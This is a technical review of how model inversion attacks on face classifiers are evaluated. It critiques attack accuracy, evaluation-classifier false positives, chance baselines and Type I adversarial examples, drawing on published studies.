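# Evaluating model inversion attacks: attack accuracy, nearest-neighbour feature distance and visual inspection

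## What a model inversion attack produces and what an evaluation must decide

In a model inversion attack, an attacker with access to a trained model tries to reconstruct its private training data, or characteristic features of that data. The model is called the target model, written T below. In most work on evaluation, T is an image classifier, which takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. In face recognition, each class is one person, and the private data are the photographs of those people that the owner used to train T. The attacker picks a class and tries to produce a picture, called the reconstruction, of the person it represents.

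*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) compares the attacker to a sketch artist who draws faces from what the model has learned. In its example, if the face recognition model that unlocks a phone leaks, a thief without the owner's photograph or name may still recover what the owner looks like. According to *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the first model inversion attack dates from 2014 and inferred patients' genetic markers from a model that recommended doses of the drug warfarin.

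The attack method depends on the attacker's access to T. With white-box access, the attacker has a full copy of T and can compute gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only submit images and see the outputs. The evaluations discussed here mostly assume white-box access, which is a harsher test of T because the attack is more likely to succeed.

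### From searching pixels to searching a generator

The first attack on face classifiers worked directly on pixels. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) trained classifiers on 400 black-and-white photographs of 40 people, each about 10,304 pixels. The search starts from a blank image and runs for at most 5,000 steps. At each step it uses the gradient to adjust every pixel in the direction that raises T's confidence that the image shows the chosen person. Against the simplest classifier, the search took 1.4 seconds on average and produced faces with sharp, recognisable features. Against networks with hidden layers, the faces were fainter or blurrier. Without white-box access, the attacker must estimate the gradient with roughly two queries per pixel at every step, and Fredrikson and colleagues put the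 time for a single experiment on the larger networks at 50 to 80 days.

Pixel search fails on modern deep networks. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, ran it against three deep face classifiers and got patterns with no visible meaning, but T assigned all of them to the intended person. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, give the usual explanation. Natural images occupy a very thin slice of all possible pixel arrangements, and a search that can change any pixel freely soon leaves that slice.

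Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to search only among images that already look like faces, and nearly all later attacks do the same. They used a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish G's images from real ones. The attacker trains this pair on public data, meaning images of the same general kind as the private data but of other people. A generator used to restrict the search in this way is called a generative prior.

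1. Choose a target class y.
2. Draw a starting list of numbers w, called the latent vector, at random.
3. Generate the image G(w), feed it to T, and use the gradient to adjust w so that the objective below gets smaller.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, then output the image G(w\*) for the best vector found.

In the notation of Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, the objective is

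w\* = argmin over w of [ −log P_T(y | G(w)) + λ · L_prior(w) ]

P_T(y | G(w)) is the probability that T gives to the target class for the generated image. Its negative logarithm, called the identity loss, is the first term of the objective. This loss is about 4.6 when the probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so reducing it makes T more confident in the target class. L_prior penalises images that look unrealistic, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Zhang and colleagues used the discriminator's score for L_prior. They ran the search from five random starting points, with 1,500 steps each, and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

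Peng and colleagues found that the generator G filters the gradient that guides the search. T's gradient with respect to the pixels is very noisy. Backpropagating it through G keeps only the parts that correspond to changes G can make, such as a wider jaw or darker hair.

Later attacks follow the same basic procedure but change its components. The Plug & Play attack of Struppek and colleagues uses a ready-made generator, StyleGAN2, which produces an image of about a million pixels from 512 numbers. It omits the penalty term because a discriminator trained on public images would pull reconstructions towards the public data and away from the private data. It also replaces the logarithmic loss, because the gradient of that loss shrinks as T's confidence rises and the image then stops changing. For each person, the attack usually generates 2,000 candidate faces, optimises the 200 that T scores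 highest, and outputs the 50 whose scores stay highest under random cropping.

None of these searches is guaranteed to find the best image, so a poor set of reconstructions may mean that T reveals little, or only that the attacker searched badly. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked a face classifier that its trainers had hardened against inversion. The standard Plug & Play attack succeeded in 10.5% of cases by the usual measure. With a different loss and a step size ten times larger, but the same generator and the same T, the attack succeeded in 69.2%.

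### The face datasets

Papers on model inversion often use three collections of photographs. CelebA and FaceScrub, both of celebrities, usually serve as private data. FFHQ, gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr, serves as public data for training the generator.

| Dataset | Size | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 images of 10,177 people | Private data, usually about 30,000 images of 1,000 people; the remaining people sometimes serve as public data |
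| FaceScrub | 530 people; 106,863 images as first listed | Private data |
| FFHQ | 70,000 images at 1024 × 1024 pixels | Public data |

FaceScrub provides links rather than images, and many of the links have died. Struppek and colleagues could obtain only 37,878 of the pictures, and they warn that a significant share are mislabelled or low-resolution. FFHQ pictures show the whole head and some background, while the other two datasets contain mostly tight crops of the face. An attack that uses an FFHQ generator on a FaceScrub classifier therefore has to generate hair, clothing and scenery that were not in T's training images.

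### Feature spaces and adversarial examples

Most measures used to judge reconstructions depend on a feature space. A deep classifier processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. The last layer gives the class probabilities. The penultimate layer's output summarises the image using features that training has made useful for telling the classes apart. Treating these numbers as coordinates places each image at a point in feature space, and the straight-line distance between two points measures how similar the images are to that network. Two photographs of one person in different light may differ at almost every pixel and still lie close together. These distances are meaningful only within the network that produced them. Struppek and colleagues found that FaceScrub photographs of the same person were on average 0.63 apart in one network's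 feature space and 168 apart in another's.

The measures tend to go wrong because of adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed so that a model gets them wrong where a person would not. In the familiar kind, a change too small to see makes a classifier give a photograph a new label. In the reverse kind, called Type I, the image changes so much that a person would give it another label, but the model keeps the old one. To make either kind, an attacker holds the model fixed and adjusts the input until the model gives the desired output, which is essentially what happens in step 3 of the attack above. Zhang and colleagues' meaningless patterns, which T accepted as faces of particular people, were adversarial examples made by an attack meant to produce portraits.

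A generative prior makes this less obvious but doesn't rule it out. Struppek and colleagues show three images generated to reconstruct one person's face. T gave each a score close to 1.0, although the images, while recognisable as faces, don't look like that person and differ strongly from one another.

### Why the obvious tests fail

That example rules out the simplest test, which is to check how highly T scores the image. The attack searches for an image that T scores highly, so a high score shows that the search worked but gives very little information about the face. When Struppek and colleagues cropped and resized the three misleading faces at random, T's average score for them fell to nearly zero, so their attack uses this kind of test to select its final images. But a filter that depends on T cannot establish whether T has been fooled. Evaluators therefore use a second model, usually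 an evaluation classifier trained on the same people and kept out of the attack.

The other obvious test is to compare the reconstruction with a real photograph, pixel by pixel. The standard measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which divides the square of the largest possible pixel value by the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The result is expressed in decibels, and higher values mean closer matches. For pixel values from 0 to 255, an average squared difference of 650 gives about 20 decibels. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reconstructed face can be perfectly recognisable but sit a little to the left of the original, or appear larger or slightly tilted. Nearly every pixel is then compared with the wrong one, so the PSNR drops even though the loss of privacy is the same.

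Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) provide some direct evidence that such measures track recognisability poorly. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, they asked five people whether they could recognise what each reconstructed image showed. They then ranked 14 classifiers by how much they leaked, once using the human answers and once using each automatic measure. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human ranking and 0 is none, a measure of structural similarity (SSIM) scored 0.29 and one that compares small patches using a neural network (LPIPS) scored 0.40. The attacks in this study recovered individual images from the gradients computed on them, which is a different problem from inverting a finished classifier, so the exact figures do not apply to model inversion. If anything, the setting favoured pixel measures, since every reconstruction had one definite original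 to match. In model inversion, the attacker targets a class with dozens of photographs, and it is unclear which one the reconstruction should be compared with. Zhang and colleagues reported PSNR when the attacker began from a blurred or partly masked copy of a particular photograph, but not when the attacker started from nothing.

### Three questions behind one score

An evaluation must determine whether an attack succeeded, but people use "succeeded" to mean at least three different things: that the image shows the target person, that the information in the image came from T, or that the image reproduces a particular private photograph. An attack can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another, and a single percentage can obscure the difference.

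Most measures assess whether the image shows the target. This was also the original criterion. Fredrikson and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker could use the reconstruction to pick the victim out of a set of faces.

Even if an image resembles the intended person, the likeness may not have come from T. Struppek and colleagues note that T needs to learn only enough about a person to distinguish them from the others on its list, and may never learn the rest. The generator fills in whatever is missing with plausible detail. Zhang and colleagues therefore included a baseline that uses only the public data, without T. When the attacker started from nothing, the evaluation classifier recognised the intended person in none of the baseline's images and in 28% to 46% of the full attack's, depending on T, which is good evidence that T supplied the identity. When the attacker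 already had a photograph with the middle of the face masked, the baseline reached 34% and the full attack 78% to 82%, so the full attack's score alone would overstate how much T revealed.

*SoK* (2025), a comparative study of data reconstruction attacks, also examines whether they reveal sensitive information or merely replicate what the attacker already knew. In one experiment, the researchers held a target model's batch-normalisation parameters, which carry statistics about the training data, fixed during training. Reconstruction got worse, which suggests that the attacks had been drawing on information in the model. But prior knowledge can also be indispensable. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) examines attacks that try to solve for the training images from mathematical conditions that the trained weights satisfy. Reconstructions got worse as the attacker knew less in advance about the data's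 range, and without such knowledge the attack did not reliably recover the originals. The prior's contribution is therefore not a contamination that a cleaner attack would avoid. The baseline is a way of estimating how much T and the prior each contribute.

Reproducing a particular photograph is a stricter criterion, and researchers disagree about whether it is the aim. Fang and colleagues define a successful attack as one whose results closely resemble the private dataset. Peng and colleagues refer to samples that represent a class. Struppek and colleagues say that they do not try to recreate the original pictures, and that a generator trained on FFHQ probably has no latent vector that would yield one. By their standard, a portrait can be a complete success even if no private photograph has its pose and setting, as long as it reveals the person's identity.

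## How an independent classifier scores a reconstruction

Researchers usually measure the success of a model inversion attack by its attack accuracy, the percentage of its reconstructions that an evaluation classifier, E, assigns to the intended person. Zhang and colleagues introduced the measure because earlier studies had mostly judged reconstructions by eye, which does not work at a large scale. *MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares a dozen attacks under common conditions, treats attack accuracy as the field's primary measure.

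E needs only the finished images, so attack accuracy can compare attackers with very different access to T. *Unstoppable Attack* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack for someone who sees only the label T gives each image. This attack scored 56.13% on FaceScrub, and the best attack they tested with full access to T scored 56.19%.

### Calculating attack accuracy

1. Train E on private photographs of the same people that T learned to recognise.
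2. Test E on photographs of those people that it did not see in training.
3. Run the attack on T to produce n reconstructions for each of the C people, without consulting E.
4. Pass each reconstruction to E and list the k people to whom E gives the highest probabilities. Count a hit if the intended person is on the list.

The formula is

Acc@k = (1/C) · Σ_c [ (1/n) · Σ_i h(c, i) ]

Here h(c, i) is 1 if E's list for the i-th reconstruction of person c includes c, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum gives the hit rate for one person, and the outer sum averages these rates over everyone. With 530 people and five reconstructions of each, E classifies 2,650 images. If 2,000 of them are hits, the attack accuracy is about 75%.

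Most papers report top-1 and top-5 accuracy. E may rank up to four other people above the target in a top-5 hit, so the hit may indicate a partial resemblance. The attacker chose the target at the start and never sees E's list, so a top-5 hit does not mean that the attacker has narrowed the target down to five people.

### Building the evaluation classifier

Zhang and colleagues set two requirements for the evaluation classifier E. It must differ from the target model T, so that an image that fools only T does not count, and it must be highly accurate. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, explain that E must be accurate because it serves as "a proxy for a human observer or an oracle".

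For CelebA, Zhang and colleagues took a published face recognition network, face.evoLVe, pretrained it on MS-Celeb-1M, a large public collection of celebrity photographs, and fine-tuned it on the 1,000 people in the private data. The resulting E classified these people with 96% accuracy. The private data contain only about 30 photographs per person, so pretraining allowed E to be trained on many more face photographs.

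Chen and colleagues reused this recipe, as did Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*. Others trained different standard networks:

| Study | Evaluation classifier | Accuracy on FaceScrub photographs | Accuracy on CelebA photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | face.evoLVe | – | 96% |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 93.0% | – |
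| Qiu and colleagues, small images | ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Qiu and colleagues, large images | Inception-v3 | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| Peng and colleagues, large images | Inception-v3 | 96.5% | 94.9% |

Researchers differ in how strictly they interpret "different from T". Liu and colleagues required E to have a different architecture from T and a higher test accuracy, and their targets scored between 83.8% and 89.7%. But one of the three networks that Zhang and colleagues attacked came from face.evoLVe, the same published system as E. In some experiments on small images, Peng and colleagues used the FaceNet design for both T and E, with a larger input size for E. Researchers also commonly train E on the same photographs as T, which may lead both networks to rely on the same accidental features. E's independence from T therefore varies, and an attack's score can change when researchers replace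 E.

Researchers have also made stronger claims over time about what the score means. Zhang and colleagues took high accuracy to mean that the images expose private information about the target. Chen and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues treat E as a stand-in for a human observer, and Liu and colleagues call it a "proxy for human judgment". E's accuracy on photographs supports this only for photographs. It cannot establish how E handles reconstructions, which come from a search for images that a classifier labels as the target.

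### The first results and their controls

Zhang and colleagues compared their generative attack with two controls, the older pixel search and the baseline built only from public data. The table gives top-1 and top-5 accuracy on CelebA when the attacker starts without any picture of the target.

| Target model | Generative attack | Pixel search | Public data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% / 53% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
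| ResNet-152 | 44% / 72% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| face.evoLVe | 46% / 76% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% |

The pixel search is a control that tests whether an image that fools T will automatically fool E. T accepted all of its patterns but E accepted almost none, so E does not simply repeat all of T's mistakes. The control used only meaningless patterns, so it does not show whether a realistic face of somebody else could fool both networks. The result does not always hold even for meaningless patterns, since *SoK* shows noise-like images, also made by pixel search, that an evaluation classifier accepted with more than 90% confidence.

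The public-data control tests whether a realistic face is enough to score a hit. Suppose the attacker starts from nothing, so the images do not depend on the target. The probabilities that E assigns an image to each of the C people add up to 1, so the expected top-1 accuracy, averaged over all C targets, is exactly 1/C, however accurate E is. With 1,000 people, this is 0.1%, which rounds to the 0% in the table.

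The generative attack's 46% is far above that level, so T must have supplied something specific to the target. This may have been a visible likeness or a pattern that classifiers respond to but people do not. The controls cannot distinguish between the two.

The public-data control matters more when the attacker starts from a damaged photograph of the target. Zhang and colleagues tried a blurred photograph, one with a mask over the centre of the face, which could leave the mouth visible, and one with a T-shaped mask over all the identifying features.

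| Starting photograph | Public data only | Generative attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 6% | 43–51% | 37–45 points |
| T-shaped mask | 20% | 58–64% | 38–44 points |
| Centre mask | 34% | 78–82% | 44–48 points |

The attack's total score varies widely, but its difference from the control varies much less, so most of the variation in the total comes from what the attacker knew beforehand.

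### Chance and forced choice

The 1/C rule also means that the same percentage can represent very different achievements. Top-5 accuracy has a chance level of 5/C.

| Task | Classes | Top-1 by chance | Top-5 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| FaceScrub faces | 530 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| Chest X-rays | 7 | 14% | 71% |
| Digits 0 to 4 only | 5 | 20% | 100% |

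The weakest attack that Liu and colleagues tested on FaceScrub scored 4.3%, more than 20 times the chance level. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a classifier of seven chest conditions, the pixel search scored 14%, the same as random guessing. For a classifier with five digit classes, Liu and colleagues used top-2 accuracy instead of top-5, because every image would have been a top-5 hit.

E also has no "none of these" output, so it assigns every reconstruction to one of its classes, even if the image shows someone who isn't in any of them. Its probabilities add up to 1, so with 1,000 people as classes, the top class may have a probability only slightly above 0.1%. Top-1 accuracy counts a match at that probability the same as a match at 99%.

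In an experiment that illustrates the effect, Chen and colleagues attacked a classifier of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, using only the digits 5 to 9 as public data. When the target was 0, the attack of Zhang and colleagues tended to produce a 6, because its generator was trained on 6s but not 0s. T classified the 6 as a 0 because it could output only the digits 0 to 4. E could classify all ten digits, including 6, so the attack scored 8% over the five targets. Chen and colleagues' own attack did produce 0s and scored 68% overall.

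An E trained only on the digits 0 to 4 could not have made this correction, because it would have had to assign each 6 to one of those five classes. Face evaluations usually have the same limitation, because E is trained on exactly the same people as T. Adding other people to E's training data would let it assign a face to someone outside T's classes, but it still could not reject a face unlike any it was trained on unless the researchers also set a minimum probability for a hit.

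A reconstruction that the classifier does not recognise as the target can still reveal something about them. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect single attributes. When the attacker started from nothing, the generative attack reproduced the target's sex in 74% of cases and the presence or absence of glasses in 90%, compared with 51% and 78% for the public-data control. The researchers had tried to choose attributes that about half the people in CelebA share, so that always guessing the more common answer would not score well. The control's 78% for glasses suggests that this did not fully succeed, so the attack's 12-point gain over the control is more meaningful than its total of 90%.

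### Two attacks with the same score

Attack accuracy is an average over people and images, so it doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Suppose two attacks each produce ten reconstructions for each of 100 people. Attack A succeeds every time for 50 people and never for the other 50. Attack B has an independent 50% chance of success with each image, whoever the target is. Both have an expected accuracy of 50%.

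| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attack accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| People with at least one hit | 50% | 99.9% |
| People with ten hits out of ten | 50% | 0.1% |

Attack A fully exposes half the people and does not expose the rest. Attack B exposes nearly everyone, although the attacker does not know which images are right. The attacker may still be able to identify them by looking for a recurring face, if the successful images show the same face and the failed ones show different strangers. To tell the two attacks apart, a reader needs the hit rate for each person, or at least the share of people with one or more hits.

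The distribution also affects how precise the score is. If the people tested represent a larger population, the standard error of the accuracy p is approximately

√( [p(1 − p) / (C·n)] · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

where ρ measures how strongly the outcomes for one person resemble one another. For attack B, ρ is 0 and the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. For attack A, ρ is 1 and the standard error is 5 points, the same as if the attacker had produced one image per person. The other nine images added no information about how many people the attack can expose.

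Real attacks may come close to this extreme. Qiu and colleagues applied an add-on called LOMMA to two existing attacks and produced five images per person. The attack of Chen and colleagues then reached 71% accuracy, but scored 0.000 on a 0-to-1 measure of how much of the variety in the private photographs the images covered. The attack of Zhang and colleagues reached only 56% accuracy but scored 0.83 for variety. The first result suggests that each person's five images were almost duplicates, in which case attack accuracy counted nearly the same picture five times.

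Published error bars may not show how unevenly an attack treats different people. For one attack, Qiu and colleagues give an accuracy of 84.4% with an error bar of 3.6 points, which they say covers all the target labels. With five images per person, each person's hit rate can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. If these rates average 84.4%, their standard deviation must be at least 8 points. The error bar must therefore measure something other than the variation between people.

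Papers also differ in which images they average, which makes their scores hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues ran their attack five times and kept only the best image, as judged by T, whereas Chen and colleagues ran the same attack five times and averaged the accuracy of all five images. Against face.evoLVe, the top-1 result fell from 46% to 31% and the top-5 result from 76% to 53%. Other details may also have differed, but keeping only the best image should raise the score. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison, they got 29% for Zhang and colleagues' attack and 74% for Chen and colleagues' attack, which had scored 81% in its original paper. Yuan and colleagues' own attack reached 99%.

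### E's own errors and the ceiling

E can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a good likeness, and it can accept an image that does not show the target. If s is the share of reconstructions that really show the target, m the share of these that E misses, and f the share of the others that E wrongly accepts, then

attack accuracy = s · (1 − m) + (1 − s) · f

Suppose the independent classifier, E, rejects 4% of genuine reconstructions. If 40% of one attack's reconstructions are genuine and E accepts 10% of the failures, the attack accuracy is 44%. If only 20% of a second attack's reconstructions are genuine but E accepts 30% of the failures, the accuracy is 43%. The scores are almost the same, although the first attack recovered twice as many faces. Calculating the genuine share from the score requires separate evidence about how often E rejects genuine reconstructions and how often it accepts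 failures.

If every image in an attack shows the target, the formula gives a score of 1 − m, so E's misses set a ceiling. E's error rate on photographs can overstate m, so an E with 96% accuracy on photographs does not necessarily cap attacks at 96%. Yuan and colleagues report 100% against ResNet-152 on CelebA, using the recipe for E that had given 96% on photographs. One attack in the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues scored 99.8% with an E that classified 99.3% of photographs correctly. A likely explanation is that photographs include odd angles, poor lighting and wrong labels, whereas an attack searches for images that are as typical of the class as possible, which can be easier for E to classify.

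E can also be less accurate on reconstructions than on photographs. Liu and colleagues adjusted the brightness of their generated faces with gamma correction, and the attack's score rose from 38.3% without the correction to 56.1% with the setting they adopted. The correction may also have changed which images T selected for the final set, but the generator was the same. Much of the 18-point increase may therefore have come from making the images more like E's training photographs, without extracting any more information from T.

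These errors matter less when researchers compare two versions of one attack using the same T and E. Peng and colleagues, for example, averaged the Plug & Play attack's gradients over many slightly transformed copies of each image. On a FaceScrub classifier, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 93.8%. If E misses good likenesses at the same rate in both versions, its misses cannot explain the improvement. The comparison would still mislead if the new version produced more images that E wrongly accepts.

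Scores near 100% cannot separate good attacks from better ones. Yuan and colleagues considered the usual CelebA experiment too easy for their attack, so they made it harder by changing the public data. Against VGG16, accuracy was 97% with other CelebA faces as public data, 89% with FFHQ and 55% with FaceScrub. T and the private data stayed the same, so the lower scores reflect a poorer match between the attacker's public images and the private ones rather than a safer T.

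### Choosing images without leaking the answer

Many attacks produce more images than they need and keep the best. This is legitimate if a real attacker could make the same selection. Liu and colleagues, for example, used T to select images that kept the target's label under random cropping and flipping, much as the Plug & Play attack does. Any attacker who can query T can do this.

An attacker cannot use E to select images, because E was trained on the private photographs. Suppose 10% of an attack's images succeed. If researchers generate 20 independent images of each person and use E to select any that succeed, the reported accuracy rises to 88%. Selecting with E can even make random faces look like successful reconstructions. Suppose researchers generate 1,000 random faces for each of 1,000 people, without any access to T. If E's predictions are spread evenly across these people, each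 face has a 0.1% chance of matching a given person, and at least one face will match for 63% of the people.

*SoK* makes the same objection to choosing images by comparing them with the private data. It notes that existing attacks often generate extra images and present those that best match the private data, which uses information the attacker does not have. With unlimited attempts, an attacker could produce every possible image, including the private photographs. *SoK* therefore requires the final set of reconstructions to be the same size as the private dataset. Researchers may generate more and select from them, as long as they don't use the private data to do so.

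Information from E can also leak into an attack when researchers tune its settings. Yuan and colleagues found the best weight for one part of their generator's training by comparing attack accuracy and image quality at several values. A real attacker would not have E to make that comparison. But this leak is far less serious than choosing each person's images with E, because a single weight used for all 1,000 people can carry very little information about any one face.

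E's selection can also distort other measures. Chen and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues assessed image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of the reconstructions with those of real images. They calculated it only for images that E had counted as hits. Chen and colleagues did this because hits tended to have better FID scores anyway, and they wanted a measure that added information beyond attack accuracy. As a result, an attack that succeeds with 20% of its images is judged only on that 20%, while a more successful attack is judged on nearly everything it produces.

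## Reconstructions that satisfy the classifier without resembling the target

Attack accuracy is misleading if the evaluation classifier E produces many false positives, which are reconstructions it classifies as the target although they do not show it. Giving E a different architecture from the target model T helps if T's errors on such images come from quirks of its architecture, but it may not help if they come from something T learned from its training photographs, because E is usually trained on the same ones.

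Ho and colleagues argue that this happens on a large scale, and that many false positives contain the features of Type I adversarial examples.

### Type I adversarial examples

*Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) takes its name from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive and a Type II error is a false negative. Suppose a classifier f correctly labels a picture as a handwritten 3. A Type II attack changes the picture so slightly that it still looks like a 3, but f labels it an 8. A Type I attack redraws the picture as an 8, but f still labels it a 3.

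The formal definition needs a standard for what a picture really shows. Tang and colleagues use an oracle, which is an ideal classifier or a group of people whose labels count as correct. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the conditions are

Type I: f(x′) = f(x) and oracle(x′) ≠ oracle(x)

Type II: f(x′) ≠ f(x) and oracle(x′) = oracle(x)

A Type II attack changes a feature that f uses but people ignore. A Type I attack changes a feature that only people use, so the picture shows something new but f's output stays the same.

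A classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary data while ignoring some features. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues trained a small network to tell apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, one with a radius of 0.8 and the other with a radius of 1.0. The network's design forced it to ignore ten of the dimensions. It still misclassified fewer than one in 10,000 random test points, because the other 90 dimensions were nearly always enough to tell the spheres apart. But anyone who knew which ten dimensions it ignored could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's output. An evaluation classifier that labels 96% of photographs correctly could also be ignoring some features.

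Tang and colleagues also attacked FaceNet, a face recognition network that treats two faces as the same person if they are less than 1.242 apart in its feature space. Starting from 1,000 CelebA photographs, they generated faces of the opposite sex while trying to keep each one close to the original in that space. An attempt succeeded if FaceNet still matched the two faces and people saw a real face of the opposite sex. Thirty annotators judged the images, and the average success rate was 69.8%.

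Another version of the attack closely resembles model inversion. It uses the gradient to adjust the latent vector of StyleGAN, an image generator, while FaceNet stays fixed. In the six examples Tang and colleagues show, the face changes greatly but FaceNet's distance stays between 0.63 and 1.05. The main difference from model inversion is that the objective explicitly rewards moving away from the starting face. A model inversion attack has no such term, but its search may still end at a face that T accepts and that looks like someone else.

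Type I examples are also hard to filter out. Feature squeezing, a common defence, smooths an image and reduces its range of colours, then flags it if the classifier's output changes too much. With a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary digits, it caught 73% to 90% of Type II examples but only 8% of Type I examples. The Plug & Play attack's random-cropping check similarly tests how the classifier's output changes when the image is altered. It caught the three misleading faces described earlier, but Tang and colleagues' result suggests that other failed reconstructions could pass.

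Training FaceNet against Type II examples did not help much either. It then classified only 11% to 14% of the Type I examples correctly, compared with 55% after training on other Type I examples. This is a reason to be cautious about evaluators trained to resist only small perturbations.

### How closely the definitions match

Ho and colleagues compare the definition of a Type I example with that of a failed reconstruction that T accepts. In the table, x_y is a private photograph of person y, and x_r is a reconstruction meant to show that person.

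| | Type I adversarial example | Failed reconstruction that T accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | f | T |
| Original image | x | x_y |
| New image | x′ | x_r |
| Model's labels | f(x′) = f(x) | T(x_r) = T(x_y) = y |
| Oracle's labels | oracle(x′) ≠ oracle(x) | oracle(x_r) ≠ oracle(x_y) |

The conditions differ only in notation. If the image also transfers to E, so that E(x_r) = y, it is a false positive in the attack accuracy.

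Ho and colleagues are right to call this a mathematical equivalence, but it establishes very little, because both definitions require only that a model gives two images the same label and the oracle does not. Defined this way, "Type I adversarial example" is close to being another name for "false positive", since an ordinary mistake meets the same conditions. For example, if T confuses a stranger's holiday photograph with person y, that photograph and x_y satisfy every line of the right-hand column, although nobody optimised either image.

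The causal claim is that the attack's search gives an image features that classifiers respond to and people do not, and that these features work on E as well as on T. This does not follow from the definitions, so only experiments can support it.

### Why an image that fools T may also fool E

Researchers found this kind of transfer in classifiers well before anyone applied it to model inversion. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred images by repeatedly making random changes and keeping the versions a classifier scored highest. The classifier assigned more than 99% confidence to many images that people could not recognise.

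Some of these images made sense once a viewer knew the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal. The search had produced the features that distinguish a class from the others on the list, without the rest of the object. Two classifiers trained on the same images may well learn the same distinguishing features, in which case an image containing them can fool both.

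To test this, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune bred images on one network and showed them to another that had learned from the same data.

| Networks | Task | Images with the same top label from both |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, different random starting weights | 1,000 kinds of object | 64.4% |
| Same architecture, different random starting weights | 10 digits | 46.0% |
| Bred on GoogLeNet, tested on AlexNet | 1,000 kinds of object | 20.7% |
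| Bred on AlexNet, tested on GoogLeNet | 1,000 kinds of object | 17.3% |

Changing the architecture reduced transfer on the object task by about two thirds, but the remaining rate was still well over 100 times the roughly 0.1% expected by chance among 1,000 classes. The second network was often less confident than the first. Even with matching architectures, both networks were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 6.1% of the object images. Attack accuracy does not measure this difference in confidence.

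The same thing could happen with faces. Suppose only one of the 530 people in FaceScrub has a long grey beard. Both T and E may learn to identify him mostly by the beard, and a reconstruction that puts a similar beard on a stranger could satisfy both networks. The beard is a visible feature of the target, but other features that T and E share might be textures or patterns that mean nothing to a person.

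The noise-like images in *SoK* are an extreme example of the meaningless kind. An evaluation classifier accepted them with more than 90% confidence. E can therefore be highly confident in an image that shows nothing recognisable, so it cannot simply stand in for a human observer.

The images do not show how often this happens, because *SoK* does not give the number of attempts. It also does not specify whether the pixel search that produced them ran on the evaluation classifier, E, or on a separate target model, T. If it ran on E, the images show that E can be fooled but not that errors transfer to it from T. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where the search ran on T, E accepted almost none of the resulting patterns. Noise is also easy for a person to discard. Generative attacks produce portraits, and a realistic portrait of the wrong person is a more serious problem for evaluation.

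### Testing transfer with failed reconstructions

Ho and colleagues measured how often E accepts portraits that do not show the target. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Attack T and collect the reconstructions.
2. Keep the failures, as judged by a multimodal model that compared each reconstruction with real photographs of the target.
3. As a control, draw the same number of faces at random from FFHQ and assign each one a random identity from the private data.
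4. Pass both sets to E and count how often its label matches the intended or assigned identity.

The FaceScrub experiments used the Plug & Play attack on a ResNet-18, and the CelebA experiments used Yuan and colleagues' attack on a VGG16.

| Private data | Evaluation classifier | Failed reconstructions accepted | Control faces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
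| FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

None of these evaluators had the same architecture as the target model. MaxViT, which is partly a transformer and quite unlike ResNet-18, still accepted nearly three quarters of the failures. In 18 further combinations of attack, target model and public data, Ho and colleagues found acceptance rates from 41% to 94%, compared with 0.94% or 0.00% for the controls.

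The figures depend on who decides what counts as a failure. In a separate comparison that used human judgement as the reference, E accepted 43.7% of the failures. This is lower than most of the other results, but it would still mean that E accepts a large share of the images it should reject.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that E is a poor check on T. It is weaker evidence that adversarial features are the reason, because Ho and colleagues assigned the control's identities at random. That makes the control's expected acceptance rate the chance level, 0.19% for FaceScrub and 0.1% for CelebA. InceptionV3's 0.94% is somewhat higher but still far below 89%. Because the number of classes largely determines the control's result, the control gives almost no information about how E treats wrong faces that look a little like the right one.

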